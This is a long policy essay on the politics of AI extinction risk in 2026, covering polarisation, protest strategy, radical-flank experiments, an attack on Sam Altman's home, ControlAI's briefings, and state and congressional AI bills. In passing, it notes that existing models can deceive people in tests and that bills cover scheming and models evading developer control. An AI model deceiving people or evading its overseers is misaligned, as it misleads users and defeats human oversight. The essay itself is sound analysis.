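The exit polls don't show that AI won votes for Democrats, because someone who had already decided to vote against Trump's party could name AI as one more reason. But the winners' explanation matters for polarisation even if it is wrong. Representative Greg Casar called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake" and said that the new Democratic majority must protect people from "AI billionaires". If Democrats believe the issue helped them, they will probably talk about it more, and Republican voters will hear more about AI from people they oppose.

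Trump responded to the results by promising to veto legislation from a Democratic Congress. This weakens the case for relying on one party, at least until 2029, because Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him. Trump might not see a bill with Cruz's name on it as a Democratic demand.

The pessimists' prediction has been the most accurate so far, since liberals and conservatives moved apart as AI became more prominent. This is a weak test of the prediction, because many advocates ignored the advice to stay neutral, and nobody knows whether following it would have made a difference.

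### A country where the parties have not split

AI has not become polarised everywhere. In Britain, ControlAI's call for binding rules has drawn support from Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat politicians, among others. A Conservative government held the summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 and founded the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. The Labour government elected in 2024 kept the institute and later renamed it the AI Security Institute.

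British politicians may agree more easily because they have less at stake. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so British ministers would be restricting fewer domestic businesses. Many of ControlAI's supporters sit in the House of Lords and do not face elections. Few Britons have based their vote on AI, so the parties have had little to gain from fighting over it. The agreement is therefore consistent with both the pessimists' account and the case for neutrality, and it might not survive an election in which AI was a major issue.

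British climate policy is another useful comparison. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008 with only a handful of MPs voting against it. The agreement between the parties ended in October 2025, when the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the act. By then, Labour and Conservative governments had been using it to set limits on emissions for most of two decades.

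## What protest movements do to moderate advocates

Concern about extinction can also become associated with protesters. In September 2025 the policy writer Anton Leicht urged donors and established safety organisations to keep away from efforts to build a popular movement. He thought the cause had two assets, genuine public support for regulation and the credibility of its experts, and a movement would put both at risk.

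### Leicht's argument

Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that people who join a movement commit themselves to a broad idea and a few specific demands, and tend to treat a change of demand as a betrayal. But the most useful AI policy keeps changing, for example when Chinese models catch up or when companies shift computing power from training models to running them. He thinks a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, would have had an unworkable demand by 2025. He compares this with the Brexit campaign, which united people with very different motives behind a single demand. Its leaders then struggled to interest the same people in anything else.

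Supporters of an AI safety movement would also find it hard to tell whether they were winning. Road safety campaigners can stay focused on their purpose as they move from seat belts to speed limits because they can count deaths, but there is no similar way to measure a fall in the probability of extinction. Some apparent victories may even be setbacks, as when a company stops releasing its most advanced models but keeps using them internally.

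Leicht expects supporters of neighbouring causes to take over a movement that has no steady demand or measure of progress. Many people would join because they dislike large corporations or worry about discrimination or the environment. Their demands are easier to explain and satisfy, so these people would gradually set the movement's direction.

He also worries that organised campaigns could make existing public support look fake. He thinks the Senate's 99–1 vote on state AI laws went as it did because senators believed the opposition was genuine. If safety donors had organised that opposition beforehand, critics could have called it astroturf, a paid campaign that imitates a grassroots one. A politician who sees 5,000 protesters cares less about their votes than about what their presence suggests about millions of other people, and it is much weaker evidence if somebody recruited and placed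 them.

Experts would also suffer. Few people know the field well enough to tell its factions apart, so opponents could blame a careful researcher for whatever a protester said or did. Leicht recalls how AI safety was damaged by the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who gave heavily to effective altruist causes before his fraud conviction.

### What has happened since

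Campaigners' demand has changed less than Leicht expected. PauseAI has called for a pause since 2023. On 20 October 2026, activists across the United States demanded something very similar, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Leicht was more accurate about the details. The bills from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would pause work above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the figure he had given as an example of an outdated demand. A low limit can still stop nearly everyone, but it is a poor way to identify dangerous models because developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of computing.

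Progress is as hard to see as he said. Outsiders could not verify that Anthropic had postponed its next model, and the company's suspension of general releases resembles his example of a victory that may not be one. Failures are easier to see. Campaigners could count incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, as road safety groups count crashes, but they would depend on companies to report them, and the count might fall simply because companies had become more secretive.

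The evidence on capture is mixed. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the organisers' page for the October protest, lists 18 partners, including the climate group Sunrise Movement, Women's March, National Nurses United, Schools Drop ICE and Stop the AI Race, which campaigns against developing superintelligence. Most of the 18 work mainly on other causes, as Leicht predicted. But they signed up to a demand to freeze AI, and the first quotation on the page is from someone who puts the chance of AI killing all humans above 10 per cent. So far, these groups have adopted the extinction campaigners' demand rather than replacing it. However, the list leans heavily to the left, so the coalition could hasten a partisan split even if it never stops campaigning on extinction.

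In London the motives were more varied. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes the march of February 2026, which PauseAI organised with a new group called Pull the Plug. Frieda Lurken co-founded both Pull the Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Her group wants citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how AI develops, and an assembly might well decide against a pause. One marcher, a musician, wanted licences for legitimate uses of AI. The joint march drew far more people than PauseAI's protest the previous summer, which had drawn a few dozen. Hundreds joined a later PauseAI march, where all three protesters quoted in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* spoke of human extinction. Three people chosen by a reporter can't represent a crowd, but protesters were clearly still raising extinction after PauseAI's alliance with Pull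 the Plug.

Opponents accused the movement of being manufactured. They attacked Jacob Coxon's helpers and his old scholarship, and they could also point to the movement's funding. An anonymous donor who works in the AI industry backs Pull the Plug, and technology insiders fund several other campaigns, according to a newspaper report reproduced as Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*.

The accusation seems to have done less harm than Leicht feared, perhaps because the surge in support followed the news so closely. PauseAI says that about 100 people a week volunteered after the Hugging Face attack, twice as many as before, and that 681 did so in the week of Coxon's warning. Donors can pay for staff to welcome volunteers, but they don't decide when people volunteer. A year earlier, in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, a member of the protest research group Social Change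 Lab had listed what movements need to grow. One item was a "trigger event", such as the Chernobyl disaster for opponents of nuclear power, and AI had not yet had one. On that account, such events mostly amplify existing movements, which is a reason to build one early.

### The radical flank effect

Researchers have tested Leicht's fear for the experts more than any other part of his argument. They use the term "radical flank effect" for the influence of a movement's extreme wing on support for its moderate wing. The sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the idea in a 1984 study of American civil rights organisations. He found that white donors gave more to moderate groups such as the NAACP after more radical black organisations appeared.

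Psychologists can explain why radical protest might help moderates or hurt them. People may judge a moderate group by contrast with a radical one, so that a march seems reasonable beside a riot. Or they may associate the two groups, so that their dislike of the rioters spreads to the marchers.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tried to separate how one group's radical tactics and its radical demands affect people's opinion of a moderate group. They ran two online experiments, one about animal rights with 1,116 Americans and one about the climate with 1,656. Each participant read about two groups. The first had either a moderate or a radical demand and used either peaceful or radical tactics. In the climate experiment, it wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to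 end all use of fossil fuels within one, and its members either held marches and teach-ins or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. The second group was moderate, and its description was the same for every participant in an experiment.

Support for the moderate group depended on the first group's tactics. When those tactics were radical, average support for the moderate group was 5.25 instead of 5.01 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment, and 73 instead of 69 out of 100 in the climate experiment. Both differences are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Republicans and Democrats reacted alike, and support for the wider cause did not fall. However, support for the group using radical tactics fell, by about one point out of seven in the animal rights experiment.

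Radical *demands* had no detectable effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. This counts against the popular version of the Overton window, in which demanding a ban on superintelligence makes mandatory testing look modest. PauseAI makes a far-reaching demand but forbids its members to break the law. If the experiments are a guide, it neither helps nor harms a think tank that wants audits. In the animal rights experiment, the radical demand reduced support for the group that made it by nearly two points, twice as much as the radical tactics did. But that group demanded that everyone stop eating and using animals, which is probably less popular than pausing AI.

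Simpson and his co-authors acknowledge that their method favoured contrast, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other. Outside a laboratory, people may hear about them months apart. But the effect also appeared in a real campaign. In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) studied a week in November 2022 when the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London. YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people just before and just after the protests about both Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth, a conventional environmental charity. The share who supported the charity's goals rose from 50.4 to 53.7 per cent.

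The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) presents this rise as 2.02 million new supporters won by the radical flank. The fund pays for disruptive protest, and its figure is too high. The United Nations climate conference COP27 took place during the same fortnight and could have raised support for any environmental charity. The researchers therefore also checked whether support for Friends of the Earth grew more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. It did, but the link was weak. Social Change Lab, where some of the researchers worked, reports that average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points and that each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support for the charity. If both numbers are in the survey's own units, the protests explain about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in average support, or roughly a third.

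For anyone who wants a law, public support for the policy matters more than a charity's popularity, and people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil did not become more supportive of climate policies. People who already disliked environmental groups may have become more hostile to the policies, and sympathisers more supportive, but the pattern was too weak to be sure.

Other experiments are less encouraging. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation Policies* tested a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens, who read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the group, willingness to join the movement and support for climate policies. A moderate group did not benefit. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues,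 2024) found that moderates gained support from a violent flank in a British experiment with 485 people. In an American experiment with 455 people, the moderates did not clearly gain support and the radicals lost it.

Two smaller studies, described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), found that disruptive protest damaged the activists' image but did not reduce support for climate action. They had 178 and 511 participants, so they could easily have missed a loss of support that was visible among 8,001 participants. Together, the experiments suggest that moderates have little to fear or gain from a radical flank. The risk to the policy looks more serious, and it comes from tactics that most AI campaigners reject.

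### Whether people can tell the groups apart

Leicht knew of this research. He accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only if the public sees the two as clearly distinct and cannot link them, and he doubts that AI safety groups could meet that condition. Simpson and colleagues similarly warn that the benefit could shrink, or even turn into harm, if opponents convinced the public that the factions were one group.

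In 2023 Grant Shapps, the Conservative energy secretary, called the Labour Party the "political wing" of Just Stop Oil. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) found in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* that newspapers also took an interest in the group's links with Dale Vince, a green energy entrepreneur who had given money to both Just Stop Oil and Labour. Labour's leaders had called the protesters "pathetic", but that did not stop the accusation.

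The accusation does not seem to have done lasting damage. Support for new oil and gas licences rose in the summer of 2023, mainly among Conservative voters, but had fallen back by February 2025. Berglund and his co-authors attribute the rise to the government's arguments about energy security, not to the protesters. Most people could hardly have been reacting to Just Stop Oil's demand, since only 17 of 250 people in a small survey could describe it accurately, although 83 per cent had heard of the group. Labour promised to issue no new licences and won the 2024 election, though for many other reasons.

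AI safety groups have many similar links. Nate Soares, who briefs members of Congress, spoke at the Stop the AI Race protest. Its organiser, Michaël Trazzi, had held a fellowship for making videos about AI safety. Leicht mentions that MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, had begun steering people towards movement-building. Foundations that fund research also fund advocacy. These links don't prove that anyone directs the whole field, but Shapps did not need that kind of proof.

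Whether the links matter depends on the audience. Few voters know which foundation pays for which group, so they may see the groups as quite separate. Officials are better informed. Leicht writes that senior members of the Trump administration already watch where AI safety money comes from and discount advice they can trace to its main funders. He doesn't name the officials, but the claim is plausible. The flank experiments asked ordinary people about groups they had never heard of, so they are weak evidence of how an official who has read the grant records would react. Leicht's condition could hold for public opinion but fail for private access, which moderate advocates mostly depend on.

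A researcher could test Leicht's proposed mechanism by describing a moderate AI policy group and a group that blockades data centres to participants, and telling half of them that the same foundation funds both. If that half supported the moderate group less than the other half did, Leicht would be right about the mechanism. The researcher should then repeat the test with congressional staff.

### The protests and the attack on Sam Altman's home

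AI protests have mostly been too small and too polite to count as a radical flank. The Stop the AI Race protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer. The protesters wanted chief executives to commit to a pause if every other company did the same, which many of those executives might accept in principle. In 2025 a handful of activists went on hunger strike, including Trazzi, who spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London office. Pull the Plug has gone a little further by interrupting an industry dinner and an AI conference. One woman's speech at the conference got 153,000 likes on Instagram.

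Advocates' statements have caused more trouble than protests. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, hired John Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later. Transformer reports that podcast clips had surfaced of him saying people should respond to the AI race by going to the companies' laboratories to "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want AI shut down. By publicly rejecting his words, the center followed the flank research's advice that moderates make their difference from radicals obvious. But the episode also shows that a respected expert group can take on a movement's problems by hiring one person.

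In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat purportedly made by a senior member of the group Stop AI, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. Before dawn on 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a manifesto with the names and addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about extinction risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". This is the situation Leicht had in mind, in which a stranger's crime is linked to an organised group, here through its chat server.

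No one appears to have measured what the attack did to the reputation of AI safety groups. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center happened to run one survey before it and one after, and the share of Americans who wanted more regulation of AI hardly changed. The surveys would have detected a large backlash against regulation, but not a loss of trust in the groups that campaign for it.

Lawmakers did not obviously withdraw either. Soares had spoken at the San Francisco protest weeks before the April attack, and in September members of Congress crowded into his meeting. By then the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation had shifted the debate, so the turnout doesn't show that the April attack did no harm. An official who quietly stopped answering emails in May would have left no public record. Still, Leicht expected a movement's worst moments to be used against everyone in the field, but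 Coxon's opponents that autumn mostly criticized his funding and his publicist.

### The case for organising anyway

Leicht's critics reply that the anger exists whether or not safety advocates organise it. After the attack on Altman's home, people with no evident connection to AI safety joked about it and offered to pay the suspect's bail, as others had celebrated the killing of a health insurance executive in 2024. Police arrested two more people for shooting at the same house within the next 48 hours, and they reportedly had no connection to the first suspect. Transformer argues that if advocates keep quiet, they leave this anger to populist politicians, industry lobbyists and lone radicals.

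The essay adds that politics gives angry people something lawful to do. Climate activists have warned of catastrophe for decades, and attacks on oil executives have not multiplied. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because few climate activists think everyone will die within five years, and a person who believes that about AI has a stronger motive for desperate acts. The suspect in the Altman case had also found a lawful group, and if the charges are true, that did not stop him. One case can't settle whether such groups prevent violence, since nobody knows how many people a group like PauseAI has talked out of it. A useful study would compare people who believe in the danger and belong to such a group with people who believe in it but don't belong to one.

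The critics have a stronger case when they question what quiet expert work has achieved. It helped to produce President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump rescinded, and parts of the European Union's AI Act, which European officials were preparing to weaken and delay by late 2025. California's SB 1047 was the sort of moderate, technical bill that experts recommend, but the companies still fought it and the governor vetoed it. However, Britain still has its AI Security Institute, and California and New York later passed safety laws. That record is modest, but public pressure, the critics' alternative, has hardly any record and has not yet produced a federal law either.

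Protest can work alongside expertise. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab gives the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked main roads in 2021. The public disliked the group, and the group said it had failed. But Rogers told Transformer that it drew attention to home insulation, and that more moderate groups then won policy changes. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British branch, looks to the campaign against the slave trade, in which parliamentarians worked with a mass movement. That campaign took 20 years, from 1787 to 1807, to win its first major law. Miller and others who expect superintelligence soon believe there is less time than that.

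Leicht told Transformer that he has no solution to one problem his critics raise, the huge gap in knowledge between the small community of insiders and everyone else.

### Leicht's alternative

He proposes a variety of narrow groups rather than one broad movement. Each would speak for people with a particular stake in AI, such as workers, artists or parents. His model is Encode, which presents itself as a voice for young people and has made progress by campaigning for laws against child sexual abuse material. A single-issue group is harder for other causes to take over. If it misbehaves, it is less likely to harm safety researchers, because the public does not think of it as a safety group. The local campaigns against data centres, which had a single issue and genuine community support, suggest that such groups can beat a much richer industry.

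The proposal has the same weakness as every indirect route, since people who organise to protect artists' copyright have no particular reason to support limits on superintelligence. It is also hard to reconcile with Leicht's own worry about manufactured support. Unless the narrow groups arise without help, which would leave donors nothing to do, safety donors have to pay for them. If a reporter found the grant, a group that took safety money but was not "identifiable as primarily safety-focused", as Leicht puts it, would look more like astroturf than PauseAI does, because PauseAI is open about what it wants. In September 2026 the Stanford Review placed Encode in the network behind the summer's warnings, despite its narrow brand.

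## Whether political attention becomes binding law

Protesters, experts and company insiders have all won politicians' attention, but attention reduces the risk of extinction only if it leads to rules that AI companies have to obey. Each step towards such rules is harder for a politician than the last. Signing a statement takes a few minutes. A speech goes on the record, where opponents can quote it. A bill takes up staff time and gives critics a text to attack. Voting means taking a side, which may lose the politician donors or supporters. Enforcing a law is the hardest step, because a government has to fine or stop a powerful company and then defend the decision in court.

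Most proposals do not become law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an industry group's count of 1,134 AI bills in American state legislatures in 2025, of which 131, or about one in nine, became law. Few of the 131 had anything to do with extinction.

### Kingdon's three streams

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon published an account of why the American government takes up some issues and ignores others, based largely on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three "streams" that mostly run separately. In the first, people come to see some condition as a problem, often because of a disaster or a new statistic. In the second, specialists work out policies, sometimes for years before anyone wants them. The third is politics, which includes elections, the public mood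 and who controls the committees. A major law becomes likely when someone attaches a ready policy to a pressing problem while the people in power are willing to act.

Kingdon called such a moment a policy window. The Overton window, by contrast, is a range of policies. A policy can stay inside that range for decades without a policy window ever opening.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three conditions holds a third of the time, independently of the others. All three then hold together about 4 per cent of the time. Doubling the time the public spends worrying about AI would raise this to about 7 per cent, while always having a good bill ready, with no change in public attention, would raise it to 11 per cent. In reality the conditions are not independent, since worried voters can change who wins elections, but the example shows why drafting a bill before a crisis can help campaigners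 more than raising extra alarm during one.

Policy windows also close. The event that opened one drops out of the news, or the officials who cared about the issue leave. Politicians who tried and failed may not want to spend more time on it. Others take a small step and feel they have dealt with the problem.

In September 2026, Congress had a problem to address, after the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's warning, and several draft bills. But political conditions were unfavorable, because an election was approaching and the president opposed new limits. Kingdon's account makes the absence of a law that autumn unsurprising, however many members were alarmed.

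### ControlAI's briefings

In Britain, ControlAI has spent more than a year taking the extinction argument directly to legislators. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the strategy, found that most of them had never heard of superintelligence or of what it would take to prevent it. He believes that this lack of information is what holds politicians back, and that most organisations working on AI policy have misunderstood this. These organisations worry about respectability and the Overton window, as if politicians already knew about extinction risk but felt unable to mention it.

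Alfour divides the work into four steps: attention, information, persuasion and action. ControlAI gets politicians' attention with unsolicited emails, and the public's with advertisements. It then briefs politicians in person, often showing them the one-sentence statement on extinction that the heads of the leading AI companies signed in 2023. Alfour considers persuasion the easiest step and largely skips it, because politicians already want to stay alive. Action is harder because a single legislator has little power, so the campaign has to find something useful for each one to do. ControlAI was only beginning to concentrate on this step in early 2026.

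Some experts had told Alfour that politicians could not listen to talk of extinction or binding regulation, and that he should stick to current issues. By February 2026 the group had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 had supported its campaign. Alfour also credits the campaign with two debates in the House of Lords that January, one about extinction risk and one about a possible international moratorium on superintelligence.

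If everyone who signed had first been to a briefing, up to three quarters of those briefed became supporters. That is hard to reconcile with what the experts had told Alfour. But politicians who accept a meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the invitation. One reader of Alfour's account asked how much effort each signature had taken, and whether a campaign with ten times the money could get 350 of the 650 members of the House of Commons to sign. The answer depends on how many politicians ControlAI approached without success.

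The supporters signed a fairly mild statement. It notes that prize-winning scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a priority, praises specialised AI for its benefits to growth and public services, and describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. It then asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. Labour made that promise in its 2024 election manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without asking for anything new. The statement does not call for a ban or a pause, and signatories do not have to say they believe extinction is likely.

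Alfour's critics think the signatures prove little. Apart from the 35 or so MPs, the supporters were members of the House of Lords or of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, which cannot regulate advanced AI for the whole country. The reader who counted the MPs also pointed to an early day motion of 3 February 2026 about the dangers of chatbots, which 33 MPs had signed. MPs can sign such motions easily, and the Commons hardly ever debates them. Because the two numbers are similar, the reader argued, perhaps a few dozen MPs simply dislike AI and will sign most things against it. The comparison is useful, but it would show this only if many of the same MPs signed both, and the reader did not compare the names.

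The reader was also unimpressed by the debates. He estimated that the Lords discuss five to ten issues every working day, so two debates in a month with 15 sitting days would be 1 to 3 per cent of the business. As a harder test, he suggested asking whether any MP counted an AI takeover among the five political issues they spent most time on, and he guessed that none did.

Another reader distinguished "fake" political actions, such as signing a vague statement, from "real" ones, such as passing a law that stops companies making a lot of money. Information might be enough for the first kind, but the second would require politicians to accept the underlying view of the danger. Alfour replied that he wanted to build a series of public actions, each harder and more important than the last. The plan is reasonable, and a signature is a natural first step. Social psychologists have found that people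 who agree to a small request are sometimes readier to agree to a larger one. But politicians can also sign a statement to end the discussion.

Even 350 signatures alone would not produce a law, because the British government controls most of the Commons' time and decides which major bills come before it. Ministers matter much more than backbenchers, and they also hear from the companies. ControlAI's work could still help if a crisis makes a government want to act, since more than 100 lawmakers would already know the subject.

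Events in the United States since Alfour published his figures have been a rough test of his claim about information. The members of Congress who questioned Nate Soares in September seemed new to the subject, as Alfour would predict. By December, dozens of members had spoken about the danger, but Congress had still passed nothing. Three months is a short time for Congress, especially around an election, but ignorance can no longer explain most of the delay.

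A fairer test of the briefings would be to invite a random half of several hundred legislators and wait a year before approaching the rest. If the invited half gave more speeches about losing control of AI, or proposed more amendments to bills, the campaign could reasonably claim credit. The comparison would need to include everyone invited, even those who refused, because legislators who accept may already be more interested in the issue.

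### State laws from before the surge

The most important American laws on catastrophic AI risk came from states, and they came before Coxon's resignation.

California's SB 1047 addressed harms such as mass casualties and would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law based on a model's size and cost could give people a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous.

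He then asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later he signed a weaker bill by the same author, Scott Wiener. This law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, to report serious safety incidents to the state, and not to punish employees who raise concerns. It explicitly includes a model evading its developer's control as a possible cause of a catastrophe. But it does not limit what companies may build, so a company could publish its safety plan, follow it and lawfully develop superintelligence. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions.

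New York's RAISE Act was also weakened before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. In both states, legislators passed a stronger bill than the governor would sign, and most voters never saw the negotiations. Public attention is hard to sustain through that stage, when companies can still lobby the governor in private.

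In Utah, the obstacle was the White House. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked at Google, proposed a bill that would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent.

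Fiefia's victory is the kind of evidence Overton's model requires, because he is a Republican who proposed AI safety rules against the wishes of a Republican president and won higher office. Voters may have chosen him for other reasons, but the bill evidently did not prevent his election. A policy can therefore be safe for a politician to support and still fail because someone else blocks it.

The European Union's AI Act has applied rules to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. Its accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among the risks developers should assess. European politicians agreed on the act in late 2023 and early 2024, so the alarm of 2026 did not cause it either.

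These laws cannot be credited to the September surge. Earlier public discussion, such as the 2023 letters, may have helped, but experts and a few committed legislators did most of the visible work. Any estimate of *p*, the difference that public debate makes to the chance of an effective law, should start from the fact that several modest laws passed while AI was a low priority for voters.

### What Congress had before September

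Congress also had bills on the subject before most of its members were paying attention. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to have the Department of Energy test advanced systems before release. Congress Docket, an unofficial guide to bills, shows that the act's definitions cover loss of control, "scheming behavior" and artificial superintelligence. Developers who broke the law would be fined at least $1 million a day. According to a June 2026 copy of LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced and had not moved since.

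On Kingdon's account, this bill was a policy without a pressing problem. Partisanship and timid wording cannot easily explain why it did not advance, because it had sponsors in both parties and addressed extinction more directly than any law a state had passed.

A second proposal came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their first draft would have suspended state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and Broadband Breakfast reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the suspension.

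The pair introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, just after the Hugging Face attack became public. It covers developers who train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and deals with risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. But one clause would have stopped states from adding their own requirements in these areas, which are also the core of California's and New York's laws. If the federal rules turned out to be weaker than the state laws, the act could have left the country with less protection than before.

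The November election apparently changed this. On 19 November Trahan released an outline in which the federal rules would set a minimum and stricter state laws would remain in force, though she had not published the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast. Politics improved the content of a bill in this case but added nothing to public understanding of extinction risk.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

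Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September, when *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, described it as "forthcoming". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Coxon resigned five days after the announcement, so he cannot have inspired the bill. But his warning had given it a far larger audience by the time Sanders introduced it on 23 September.

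Sanders and Casar changed the central definition in those three weeks. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Under the version they introduced, the system must exceed human performance across most domains, according to the release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The first wording could have banned AI that was only as capable as a person. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that equals people at most mental work. The change made the ban narrower and easier to distinguish from a ban on existing products.

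A system also counts as superintelligence if it could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. This second part of the definition comes closest to describing the danger that the sponsors fear. It is harder to apply than a count of the operations used in training, because regulators would have to judge, before a system made any attempt, whether it could disempower humanity.

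The first of the bill's three main parts is the permanent ban, which extends to systems with what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people or to modify their own functions. Existing models can deceive people in tests, so a strict reading might cover much of current AI.

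The second part is a temporary pause. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version applies to systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust each year. Until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that had not yet been released. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the pause would cover many models that people already use. People could apparently keep using those models, but the ban on modifying them might delay repairs as well as improvements.

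The third part is the department itself, which would review companies' plans before development, approve advanced systems before release, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built. The president would appoint its head, so a president who disliked the law could fill the posts quickly, approve weak rules and end the pause within months.

The bill would set prison terms of up to 20 years for company decision-makers and people outside companies who break the law recklessly, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* reports that employees who do not make decisions could be banned from the industry for ten years, while companies could lose their right to operate and be forced to dissolve. The sponsors call this a "corporate death penalty". Their own summary compares the bill's penalties to those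 for building nuclear weapons, although Landes advises readers to attribute the comparison to press coverage.

Some employees of AI companies supported the bill. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, who thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. But the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on these risks, praised the sponsors without endorsing the ban, and its head told Roll Call he wanted "a more measured approach". Casar said some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement, but the pause would not depend on one.

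By December both versions were still in committee, the Senate bill (S. 5493) in Commerce and the House bill (H.R. 10538) in Oversight and Government Reform. Both expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so Sanders has to reintroduce his. His separate bill for a moratorium on data centres, introduced in March, got no further. That spring, LegisLetter's *S. 4214* (2026) listed no Senate cosponsors for it, even though opposition to data centres was already popular.

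Yassamin Ansari, one of the original House sponsors, wants Democrats to put a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence at the top of their agenda "on day 1". Landes argues that these are three separate requests. The pause would end once the department had its rules, while only a new act of Congress could undo the ban. Separating them might help, because a member who would never vote for a pause might vote for safety reviews. It could also produce a law that only requires the reviews, and many of Ansari's colleagues might then consider the issue settled, even if she saw the law as a defeat.

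### A voluntary accord

The president responded to the September alarm with a voluntary agreement instead of a law. That month, he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord under which internal and external auditors would assess the safety of the companies' systems. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord did not rule out later regulation, and that Trump has encouraged the industry to practise "self-policing".

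Outside audits could catch a dangerous system, and companies that get used to them may later object less to a legal requirement. But a company that disliked an auditor's findings could leave the accord, and it would be most tempted to leave when a rival was about to overtake it. The accord also lets politicians say they have acted, which is one of the reasons Kingdon gives for why a policy window closes.

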